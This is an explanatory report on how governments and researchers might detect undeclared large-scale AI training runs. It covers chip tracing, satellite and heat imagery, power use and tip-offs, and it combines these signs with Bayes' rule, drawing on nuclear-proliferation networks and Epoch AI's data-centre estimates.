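# Detecting undeclared large-scale AI computing from indirect signs: methods and limits

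## What undeclared training is and what can be seen of it from outside

Training a modern AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. Governments have begun to require developers to report training that exceeds a set total. Undeclared training means training a model above such a threshold without reporting it. An outsider almost never sees the computation itself but can see what surrounds it: buildings, waste heat, electricity use, chip purchases and accounts from people who work there. Each of these is an indicator, an observable sign that is more or less likely if undeclared training is taking place.

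Some reporting duties are already law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers who train a model with more than about 10^25 FLOP to notify the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as the forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* notes. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting from developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. International limits exist only as proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify a threshold above which training would be banned outright. Those thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

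*Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, uses a milder agreement as its test case. Under this agreement, the United States and China would keep competing, but each would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation, so that neither surprises the other. The two governments are still some way from even that. After their summit in late September 2026, they agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, but the experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance.

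Export controls are another reason to look for undeclared computing. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep its lead, according to an opinion piece in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*. In these cases the offence is acquiring the chips, and the training done on them may be legal where it happens. But investigators need much the same evidence about where the chips went and what they are being used for.

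Who can collect that evidence depends on whose permission they need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods on this basis. Intelligence agencies can use satellites, informants, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence without asking the suspected state. Inspectors can enter a data centre only if its government lets them in, and chips that report their own location or use require the manufacturers to cooperate. A domestic regulator is better placed than any of these because it can demand documents from companies under its own law. Researchers with no official powers can also collect evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a public dataset of the largest AI data centres, built from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how data centres are built. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for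 Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's staff concede that some sites are too obscure to find, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

### Three questions that look like one

People tend to combine three questions under the heading of "secret AI projects": whether someone has hidden a data centre, whether someone is using a known data centre for a run they have not reported, and how much computing power has no known location or use. The answers can differ, and each question needs different evidence. A satellite image may reveal a hidden site, meaning a data centre whose owner conceals its existence or purpose from the party doing the checking. But a satellite image of a well-known campus gives no clue whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

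*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates these problems more carefully than most. In it, a "Prover", the state or company under scrutiny, declares its large clusters of AI chips and what it does with them, and a "Verifier" checks. Two of the Verifier's subgoals are to check that the declarations are accurate (1.A) and that the declared work follows the rules (1.B). The other two concern what the declarations leave out. Subgoal 2.A, the question about known data centres, is to establish that nobody is doing undeclared work on declared clusters. Subgoal 2.B, the question about hidden sites, is to establish that there are no undeclared clusters, whether inside a known data centre or standing alone.

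Baker and colleagues set no separate subgoal for unaccounted computing power, because their whole scheme works by accounting for computing power. They want permitted activity to explain all large-scale use of AI chips. They chose to count chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to track.

Their division has an uncomfortable consequence. A violator needs only one way through, and will pick the one where the risk is lowest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest subgoal. Perfect monitoring of every declared data centre does nothing about a site that nobody declared. (Baker and colleagues add that several small violations, one under each subgoal, could together make a large one, and suggest stricter thresholds to allow for it.)

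Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem differently, according to where the chips are. New chips must enter monitored facilities, chips already there must not do forbidden work, and someone must find the existing chips elsewhere. They expect this search to fail first as the permitted size of a training run falls, because smaller facilities are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. They also point out that if control over new chips worked, the search would be needed only once, when an agreement begins.

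*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips, whereas most data centres had nothing to do with AI when the paper was written, and some house classified government networks that no state would open to inspectors.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI tally that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, the tally attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, estimates that a US–China deal could track down 98.5% of existing chips,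 according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. On a stock of 20.2 million, the missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips. The number of untraced chips limits how large a hidden cluster could be, but it is weak evidence that one exists, because careless record-keeping also leaves chips untraced.

### From chip purchase to finished model

A large training run has a long physical history, and it leaves something behind at each step.

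Undeclared training begins with buying chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching customs records for a surge of chip imports into a region far beyond what its declared facilities need, and bank records for unusually large purchases of AI hardware. These signs come early and are the most specific to AI, but they do not show where the chips end up.

Next, satellite images and building permits can reveal the construction of a new site. The clearest sign of a data centre is usually its cooling equipment, which is very large for the size of the building. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish a data centre used for AI from one used for anything else.

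The site then needs either a large grid connection or its own generators. Once the chips are running, electricity demand stays high and nearly flat day and night, while in most commercial buildings it rises and falls with working hours. The heat is also steady, and Scher and Thiergart note that thermal images may show a narrow temperature range around the clock. The most distinctive activity during training is the constant exchange of data between chips. This happens on the site's internal network and, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, is not visible from outside.

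Operating a large cluster also takes people. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours (cited in Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). Many common repairs in such clusters are manual, such as reseating a connector or cleaning dust from a fibre. A big run therefore needs staff nearby for months, and any of them might talk about it, as might the builders, suppliers and researchers who already know something.

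The last sign is the model itself. If its developer releases it, outsiders can test it, and surprisingly strong capabilities might suggest that the developer used more computation than it declared. Baker and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on such tests. A model kept in-house never faces them, a dishonest developer may recognise the tester and serve different answers, and a model's behaviour reveals little about how it was trained. The tests also come after training is over, whereas Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before a violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

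### From FLOP to chips to megawatts

An analyst can't measure FLOP from satellite images or electricity bills, so a threshold in FLOP has to be converted into a number of chips and then into power. In a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the chips must together perform about 1.16×10^19 operations a second.

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Teague and colleagues put the peak speed of one H100 at just under 10^15 operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At about 40% of the peak, each H100 does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, and the run needs about 29,000 of them. They draw about 38 MW in total, at 1.3 kW per chip including cooling.

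| Size of run | Where the number appears | H100s for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | lowest proposed international ban | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 2,900 | 3.8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | highest proposed international ban | 290,000 | 380 MW |

Spreading the 10^26 FLOP run over a year reduces the requirement to just under 8,000 chips and about 10 MW, but the model arrives nearly nine months later than it would with a 100-day run. The 300,000 chips, out of today's 20.2 million, that would remain untraced under the *Plan A* estimate could complete ten runs of this size simultaneously in 100 days.

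The power figure is the least certain part of the calculation. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 10 MW of heat for 10,000 H100e, or 1 kW per chip. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. Teague and colleagues start from 70 MW for 100,000 chips alone and get about 150 MW after adding the servers and network. For 29,000 chips, these estimates give 29, 38 and 43 MW. Newer chips do the same work with less power, so all three figures will fall.

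A load of 38 MW is unremarkable for an industrial customer, though it would supply about 35,000 American homes at the rate Scher and Thiergart give (6 MW for some 5,500 homes). Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and other data centres also run day and night. A 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, put between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW.

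Whether a cluster of 29,000 chips can be detected may thus depend on whether its owner tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody tries to hide them. If the owner does try, they would not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. The chips also do not have to be in one building. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to spread training over many sites at a cost a determined state would accept (their illustration is 30% extra). Any one building might therefore draw only a fraction of the run's 38 MW.

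### The chance of being caught and the chance of being there

Suppose an analyst finds a building with a steady load of 38 MW and no obvious purpose. What to make of it depends on three numbers. The base rate, or prior, is the probability of undeclared training before anyone considers the indicators at hand. The detection rate is the share of real cases in which the indicator appears, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases in which it appears as well. (The detection rate divided by the false alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, which tells how far the indicator should move the odds.)

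A hypothetical example shows why all three matter. A country has 1,000 large industrial sites, one of which conceals a training run. An indicator appears at 90% of sites with a training run and 5% of sites without one. It will probably flag the right site, but it will also flag about 50 others, so any particular flagged site has about a 2% chance of being the right one. Software for detecting AI-written essays has the same problem. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a detector correctly flags 95 of about 100 AI-written essays, but it also flags so many human-written ones that a flagged essay has only about a 16% chance of being AI-written.

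The same confusion can arise when a search finds nothing. A 90% chance of catching a secret project if one exists is different from a 90% chance that no project exists. If analysts thought beforehand that a project was 10% likely, and a search with a 90% detection rate and no false alarms finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1%. If they started at 50%, it falls only to about 9%. Baker and colleagues use both kinds of number: the probability of detecting a violation at each subgoal, and the 90% confidence that the Prover is complying, which a Verifier might accept. Converting one to the other requires a base rate, and the base rate for a whole country is very different from the base rate for one building in it.

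A government cannot calculate how much remaining doubt it should accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, and seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, as War on the Rocks recounts, but neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

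## Combining signs into a probability: Bayes' rule and Bayesian networks

An analyst who has found several indicators at one site has to turn them into a single number. Bayes' rule does this most simply in odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. An indicator with a likelihood ratio of 1 appears as often at innocent sites as at hidden ones, so it doesn't change the odds. Concealing a site is in effect an attempt to push every ratio towards 1. This is easy for some indicators. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten rate a site's outside network traffic as a weak signal that concealment can eliminate.

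The numbers in this example are invented. One site in 1,000 is hidden, so the odds start at 1 to 999. An analyst then finds a heat signature, an anomaly in the trade records and a tip-off that all point to the same site. The table starts with a million sites to give nearly whole numbers, and each step keeps only the sites that also show the new sign.

| Sign | Rate at hidden sites | Rate at innocent sites | Ratio | Hidden sites left | Innocent sites left | Chance that the site is hidden |
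|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Heat signature | 90% | 5% | 18 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Trade anomaly | 40% | 2% | 20 | 360 | 999 | 26% |
| Tip-off | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 36 | 5 | 88% |

Judged on the heat signature alone, the site is almost certainly innocent, as in the earlier example of 1,000 industrial sites. Most of the increase in probability comes from the other two signs. Nine in ten hidden sites never produce a tip-off, so nobody could rely on tip-offs to find them. But a tip-off is strong evidence when it does arrive, because innocent sites attract them so rarely.

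### One shipment, counted twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent among hidden sites and also among innocent ones. Within each group, sites with a trade anomaly must be no more likely to attract a tip-off than sites without one. Tip-offs can easily violate this condition. For example, a reporter might notice an odd shipment in customs records and call a former employee, who agrees that the site always seemed strange. The analyst would receive this as a second warning, even though the shipment prompted it.

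These invented tip-off rates describe such a case:

| | Sites with a trade anomaly | Sites without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 20% | 3.3% |
| Innocent | 10% | 0.3% |

Across all sites, a tip-off still appears at 10% of hidden sites and 0.5% of innocent ones, the same ratio of 20 as before. Among sites with a trade anomaly, however, the ratio is only 2, because tip-offs appear at 72 of the 360 hidden sites and about 100 of the 999 innocent ones. The probability that a site with both signs is hidden is therefore 42%, rather than the 88% that a ratio of 20 would give. If the tip-off only repeated the customs record, its ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 26%.

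The order in which an analyst considers the signs doesn't change their combined ratio. If the tip-off comes first, it gets the full ratio of 20, but the trade anomaly then gets a ratio of only 2. The combined ratio is 40 either way. Multiplying 20 by 20 would count the same shipment twice.

Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Some of the innocent sites that run hot day and night are smelters or paper mills, which have no reason to import AI chips. If only 0.5% of the hot innocent sites showed a trade anomaly, rather than 2%, the anomaly's likelihood ratio would be 80, and heat and trade together would raise the probability to 59% instead of 26%. So an analyst has to work out which signs share a cause, rather than discount every combined estimate by a safety margin. A list of likelihood ratios cannot record these shared causes.

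### A small network in words

LibreTexts' *Bayesian network theory* describes a Bayesian network, or belief network, as a diagram of conditional probabilities and causal relationships between variables. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes' values. *Assessing State Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, which proposes a network for a generic state, notes that connections show which variables are relevant to each other and that missing connections show independence.

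A network for a suspected company could start with one node for undeclared training. Arrows run from it to three more nodes, for chips acquired, site built and staff hired. A fourth, for power drawn, has arrows from chips acquired and site built, because the company needs both chips and a site before it can draw the power. Investigators cannot see any of these four directly, so each has an observation below it: a trade record for the chips, a satellite image for the site, a heat or electricity reading for the power, and a tip-off for the staff. Another arrow runs from the trade record to the tip-off, because the tip-off may come from a reporter who has read the customs data.

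Each node needs a table. For power drawn it might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Chips acquired? | Site built? | Chance of a heavy, steady load |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 95% |
| Yes | No | 30% |
| No | Yes | 40% |
| No | No | 2% |

The second row covers chips in buildings the company already had, and the third covers new sites with another purpose, such as a cold store.

This table alone produces an effect that no list of ratios could. In an example that leaves out undeclared training, the company has a 5% chance of having acquired the chips and, independently, a 10% chance of having built a site. A heavy, steady load raises the probability of chips to 25%. If a satellite image then shows a new site, the probability falls to 11%, because a new site of any kind could explain the load. If the image shows no new site, the probability rises to 44%. With undeclared training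 back in the diagram, a new site would also count in favour of chips, since a secret project is likely to need both. Whether a new site then raises or lowers the probability of chips overall depends on the other tables.

The diagram also shows the limits of relying on one kind of evidence. A heat image and an electricity bill are both evidence of power use. If together they make the analyst certain that the load exists, a third reading of the load would add nothing about its purpose.

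An analyst can enter evidence at any node, including one that usually can't be observed. For example, a site's power draw is usually a hypothesis, but it becomes evidence if an inspector reads the meter. *Nuclear data evaluation with Bayesian networks* (2021), a physics paper with a short primer on the subject, points out that the distinction between hypothesis and evidence is partly arbitrary.

### Failed searches and repeated looks

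A search that finds nothing also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of hidden sites the search would miss divided by the share of innocent sites where it would also find nothing. In the worked example, 10% of hidden sites and 95% of innocent sites show no heat signature, so a clean heat image divides the odds by 9.5. The absence of a tip-off barely changes the odds, because 90% of hidden sites and 99.5% of innocent ones produce none. For a site that shows the heat signature and the trade anomaly, it lowers the probability from 26% to 25%. Analysts who enter only the signs they found, and omit those they looked for but didn't find, will overstate the probability.

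Repeating a satellite search adds little when the sites it missed are mostly ones that satellites cannot detect. Suppose that a country has a 10% chance of containing one hidden site, that a third of hidden sites are underground, and that satellites find 90% of sites above ground but none below. The overall detection rate is then 60%, and a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden site from 10% to 4.3%. A second search that finds nothing lowers it only to 3.6%, and further searches would leave it at about that level. Treating the two searches as independent would wrongly give 1.7%. After two failed searches, any hidden site is almost certainly underground, so the next search should use another method.

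Combining methods works best when they fail for different reasons. Wasil and colleagues value insiders because insiders may know things that no external method can detect. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and open-source research to be most useful when combined with inspections of the suspect sites. An inspection can rule out innocent explanations that a second image would not.

False alarms can also repeat. Suppose 5% of innocent sites show a heat signature in a single image: 4% of all innocent sites are places like smelters, which look hot every night, and the other 1% are measurement errors. Suppose also that the 90% of hidden sites that show up once always show up. A second hot image raises the likelihood ratio from 18 to about 22, but an analyst who treated the two images as independent would get 324. Even a hundred hot images would give a ratio below 23.

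Repeating some measurements does strengthen the evidence. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), evidence from a power meter builds up over a long run, and a statistical test catches most disguised training within a day. The test is "anytime-valid", which means that checking it repeatedly does not raise its overall false alarm rate above the chosen level. An ordinary test lacks this protection. With an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each day, it would almost certainly flag an innocent site at least once during a 100-day run.

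### Which input drives the answer

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time and seeing how far the answer moves. For the worked example:

| Change | Chance that the site is hidden |
|---|---|
| No change | 88% |
| Heat signature at 70% of hidden sites, not 90% | 85% |
| Trade anomaly at 4% of innocent sites, not 2% | 78% |
| Tip-off at 2% of innocent sites, not 0.5% | 64% |
| Trade anomaly partly prompts the tip-off | 42% |
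| One site in 10,000 is hidden, not one in 1,000 | 42% |

The heat sensor's detection rate, which engineers could measure fairly well, hardly matters here. Detecting every case would raise the likelihood ratio only from 18 to 20, whereas cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 90.

A sign that rarely gives false alarms is strong evidence, but it is hard to show that its false alarm rate is low. An analyst who checks 200 innocent sites and finds no tip-off at any of them can say, with 95% confidence, only that the false alarm rate is below about 1.5%. At 1.5%, the likelihood ratio for tip-offs would be about 7 instead of 20.

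The base rate depends on the smallest size of site the analyst considers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, many times the number above 10 MW. They add that large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores also run continuous loads at the smaller size. If one site in 30,000 is hidden, a site showing all three signs has only a 19% probability of being hidden.

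Sometimes nobody can defend a single figure for an input. Robust Bayesian analysis, on which *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) draws, uses a range for the input and gives a range of answers. If the tip-off in the worked example could have any likelihood ratio from 1 to 20, the chance that the site is hidden is between 26% and 88%. A government would probably prefer a single figure of 88%, but the range better describes what the analyst knows.

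### Networks for nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear analysts have been building Bayesian networks for well over a decade. *Bayesian network analysis of nuclear acquisitions* presents what it calls the first published method of its kind. The method uses a group's motivations and key resources to set a prior probability for each route to a weapon, then updates those priors as evidence comes in. The paper tested it only on a few simple scenarios, where its predictions agreed with intuition. Among other limitations, the paper says the method cannot account for deception or parallel weapons programmes. Both would be serious gaps in a network meant to find hidden computing.

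In *Development of a Bayesian Network to Monitor the Probability of Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), Holcombe and Golay filled their probability tables from theory and expert opinion. They saw this as a strength of the method because there are few cases of nuclear proliferation and the data vary from country to country.

The most fully documented network comes from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity* (Coles, Dalton and colleagues, 2011) defines its 25 nodes. The final node is a state's propensity to seek nuclear weapons, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. It depends on the state's motivation, its nuclear capability and the treaty barriers it faces. Capability covers fissile material, technology and economic capacity. Motivation has thirteen indicators, including disputes, an enduring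 rivalry, nuclear-armed allies, domestic unrest and neighbours with nuclear weapons programmes.

Coles and colleagues wanted to learn all the probabilities from two political science datasets covering more than 150 countries. The datasets gave them the frequencies for the nodes with no causes above them, such as the share of democracies among a state's neighbours. They found it infeasible to learn the rest, because the datasets had no entries for intermediate nodes like "domestic conditions", and too few states had ever sought nuclear weapons to show how much motivation matters relative to capability. They settled on a ratio of 3 to 2 and built a probability table around it.

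Three of the laboratory's experts sorted cards to rank the thirteen indicators by importance. They did not always agree; one put conventional military threat first and another put it tenth. The team then adjusted the tables by trial and error until each indicator's influence in the network roughly matched the combined ranking. They measured influence by how much knowing the indicator would reduce uncertainty about motivation. A sensitivity analysis of this network would therefore mostly reproduce the experts' ranking.

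The direction of the network's arrows also caused a problem. If thirteen yes-or-no indicators all pointed to motivation, the probability table for motivation would need 8,192 rows, one for each combination of indicators. Coles and colleagues preferred to run the arrows from motivation to each indicator, which gives every indicator its own short table and makes the probabilities much easier to assess. But once motivation is fixed, this network treats disputes, rivalry and conventional threat as independent. A state with a bitter rival is likely to have more disputes and face a larger threat, so the network may count one rivalry as three separate pieces of evidence.

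Coles and colleagues tested their network on historical data. For each past year, they compared its output with a published judgement of whether each state was then uninterested in nuclear weapons, exploring them, pursuing them or acquiring them. Across all countries and years, the full network came closer to that judgement than a version with only technical inputs 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They report that the difference is statistically significant, but their test treats every country in every year as a separate trial, even though data for the same country in consecutive years are hardly independent. They also warn that the result depends on how they convert the four historical categories into their five-step scale.

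Libya was the network's one clear failure among the sixteen countries that Coles and colleagues discuss in detail. The network gave it a low propensity throughout, although Libya pursued a weapon for part of the period. For anyone searching for secret programmes, this miss matters more than the correct low scores for countries like Belgium and Panama, which were easy cases.

Researchers tested an earlier version of the network on six African countries, using web search results after an analyst had rated each item for reliability and bias. South Africa came out highest, and the ranking broadly matched expert opinion. However, these ratings do not measure whether the items are independent, since two reliable newspapers can both be repeating one original report.

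Even a perfect version of this network would answer only part of the question about AI. Its inputs are motives and means, so it estimates something closer to a base rate for a state than to what a particular heat signature or shipment indicates. *Pathways Analysis for State Proliferators* (Mella, 2011) comes closer to physical signs by adding export-controlled technologies to an existing network. Mella ran the expanded network on nine historical cases and judged that it modelled them sufficiently, but conceded that nobody can ever truly validate a network of this type. That concession seems right, because there are few cases and the people who build these networks already know them well.

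PNNL later moved away from single large networks. In *Bayesian Model Development for Analysis of Open Source Information*, White, Whitney and Gastelum (2013) describe a set of smaller linked networks, each covering a subproblem with its own experts and data. *Developing a Validation Methodology for Expert-Informed Bayesian Network Models* (White, Gastelum and Whitney, 2014) includes a network that assesses whether open-source information about a nuclear facility is consistent with the facility's declared use, based on factors such as its location, security and safety features. This assessment is the closest nuclear counterpart to looking for undeclared training at a known data centre.

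*The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment* describes how the same project validated one of its models, which predicts whether a country will join the international nonproliferation regime. The researchers checked how well the model helped non-experts reach conclusions similar to experts' conclusions. This tests whether a network conveys expert judgement faithfully, so if the experts are wrong about a country, a network that passes will be wrong in the same way.

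Expert judgement can also be useful where data exist. *Probabilistic Model Using Correlates of Sensitive Technologies and Expert Judgement*, by PNNL and researchers at Texas A&M University, combines it with historical data because the factors behind a state's decision to seek nuclear weapons change over time.

### What exists for AI computing

Nobody appears to have published a Bayesian network for finding hidden AI computing. Work on AI verification mostly combines signs through verbal judgment or ranking. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms, including several for finding covert projects, and sorts them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international agreement on AI, judges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that the paper's methods together make it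 "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. That may well be right, but "highly unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and "together" doesn't specify whether the methods would all fail for the same reason.

*Plan A* goes further and models covert projects, but only as a best guess. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, many team members had different intuitions, and the team remains substantially uncertain and thinks more work could significantly improve the analysis.

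It would be tempting to borrow a ready-made formula from the nuclear field instead. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, offer one for the probability of detecting a secret weapons programme. They give the evader's abilities and the detectors' abilities a score each, and subtract the second from the first to get a gap. The evader starts at 20 and the detectors at 50, so the gap starts at −30. The probability of detection is then

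0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The 0.10 is the minimum probability that a programme is detected, however well it is concealed. The 0.4 sets how steeply the probability of detection falls as the evader catches up. Allison and Herzog say they chose 0.4 to match the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) target of detecting about 90% of significant diversions of nuclear material.

The formula does not produce that calibration. At the starting gap of −30, it gives a detection probability of about 99.999%, and it gives 90% only when the gap has shrunk to about −5. A slope of about 0.07 would give 90% at the start. The article also prints the formula with the opposite sign in the exponent, which gives a detection probability of 0.0006% at the start. The simulations seem to use the right sign. In the mildest scenario, the version above gives about 0.16 undetected attempts in ten years, close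 to the 0.17 that Allison and Herzog report, while the opposite sign gives about 0.32.

The mistake has little effect on Allison and Herzog's results, because they find that the slope barely changes the ten-year risk. For the same reason, the link to the IAEA does little to support those results. Their sensitivity analysis shows that the risk depends mainly on the 10% floor and on how many more states would try once evasion became easy, both of which they assumed. They also assume a base rate of one attempt every twenty years, and defend it partly by counting the secret programmes that came to light after 1991, which leaves out any that nobody discovered. They do say that their index is a way to structure analysis and not a predictive tool.

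The 90% is also a goal rather than a measured detection rate, and an agency can meet a formal goal without catching violators. Roberts, in *Can IAEA safeguards work if nuclear power grows*, examines the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity and finds that the agency appeared to meet its goals for timely detection in all of them while the states continued that activity. Even with better numbers, the formula would give only a detection rate. It contains no false alarm rate, so an analyst could not use it to interpret an alarm.

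Another proposal, presented as a raw idea on an online forum, would monitor AI computing much as banks monitor for money laundering. Investigators would collect public information on company ownership, shipments, building permits, electricity, job advertisements, satellite images and water use, and link it to show who is connected to whom. This would be a network of companies and sites, not a Bayesian network, and the proposal includes no probabilities. But it could help analysts avoid double counting by showing, for example, that two suspicious orders came from shell companies with the same owner and should be treated as one.

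Flagging a site on any single sign would produce many false alarms. If each of the seven kinds of data wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites, independently of the others, about 30% of innocent sites would have at least one flag. In a country with 1,000 large sites, investigators would have about 300 to look into. To decide which combinations of flags justify a visit, they would need to know how often innocent sites produce each combination. They could start by recording every flagged site that turned out to be a cold store.

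## Satellite and heat images: what observation of known data centres shows

The outside of the building has the fullest public record of any indicator an investigator might combine with others. For more than a year, Epoch AI has used satellite images of data centres to estimate their power and computing capacity, and its *Methodology* explains how. Because few of these sites were secret, the record is much better evidence of how well analysts can measure a data centre once they know where it is than of how well they could find one.

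### From a news story to a number of chips

Epoch AI's staff usually start by getting a rough location from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and commercial databases, then search images of the area. After learning from the press that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked across the county for large areas of freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. If they can't identify the site from the images, they look for an address in permit documents.

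Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten metres per pixel, are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. Counting the cooling fans requires purchased images with pixels of 30 cm or less.

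Next, the analyst has to identify the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans on top (those at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 each), while cooling towers have a few fans that can be several metres across. Each type has its own formula for predicting a unit's capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area. Epoch AI fitted these formulas to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The rest is arithmetic:

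IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. The peak power of the whole facility is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others.

The staff counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at a Google building in Omaha, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building stated a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

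Dividing IT power by the power per chip then gives the number of chips, but the type of chip is often unknown. In that case Epoch AI infers it from the building's owner and the chips that company is thought to have bought about three months before the site opened.

### How large the errors are

Misidentifying the type of cooling can make a power estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, its staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave a power estimate of 1.5 GW. They caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error.

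Even when the type of cooling equipment is identified correctly, product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors found so far are smaller. Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other figure to compare with, such as a power estimate from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But according to a note to the methodology, the largest error was bigger at first, and the staff then tuned the model partly on these same reference data. The range partly reflects that tuning, so the estimate for a new site could easily fall outside it.

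Overall, Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 MW, there is therefore a one in five chance that the true value is outside the range of roughly 71 to 140 MW.

The last step, from power to chips, can add a larger error. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, or about 1,180 H100e per megawatt. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, comes out at about 790. Epoch AI's entry for *Huawei Horinger*, in Inner Mongolia, gives 170 MW and 81,000 H100e, or about 480 per megawatt. An analyst who found a 100 MW site but did not know its owner could therefore estimate anywhere from 48,000 to 118,000 H100e, before allowing for any error in the 100 MW. This matters little for a famous campus whose owner is known, but the owner of a hidden site may be unknown.

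Other sources can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. The estimates may not all be independent. The developer, Crusoe, published both a power capacity and a number of chips for the site, so estimates based on these two figures would rely on the same company's claims.

### How much of the world's AI computing the database covers

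Epoch AI's database held 99 data centres at the end of November 2026, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database began with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and had grown to 86 sites and 44% by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

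All of these percentages are the share included in the database. The missing share is not an estimate of hidden computing, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, gives priority to the largest, and has only recently begun to expand outside the United States. Much of the other 54% is probably in ordinary data centres that have not yet been added.

Reading 46% as a detection rate would be just as wrong. A detection rate requires a list of real sites compiled independently of the search, and a search that tried to find all of them. Epoch AI had neither, and it often had the owner's help.

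### Checking companies' announcements against dated images

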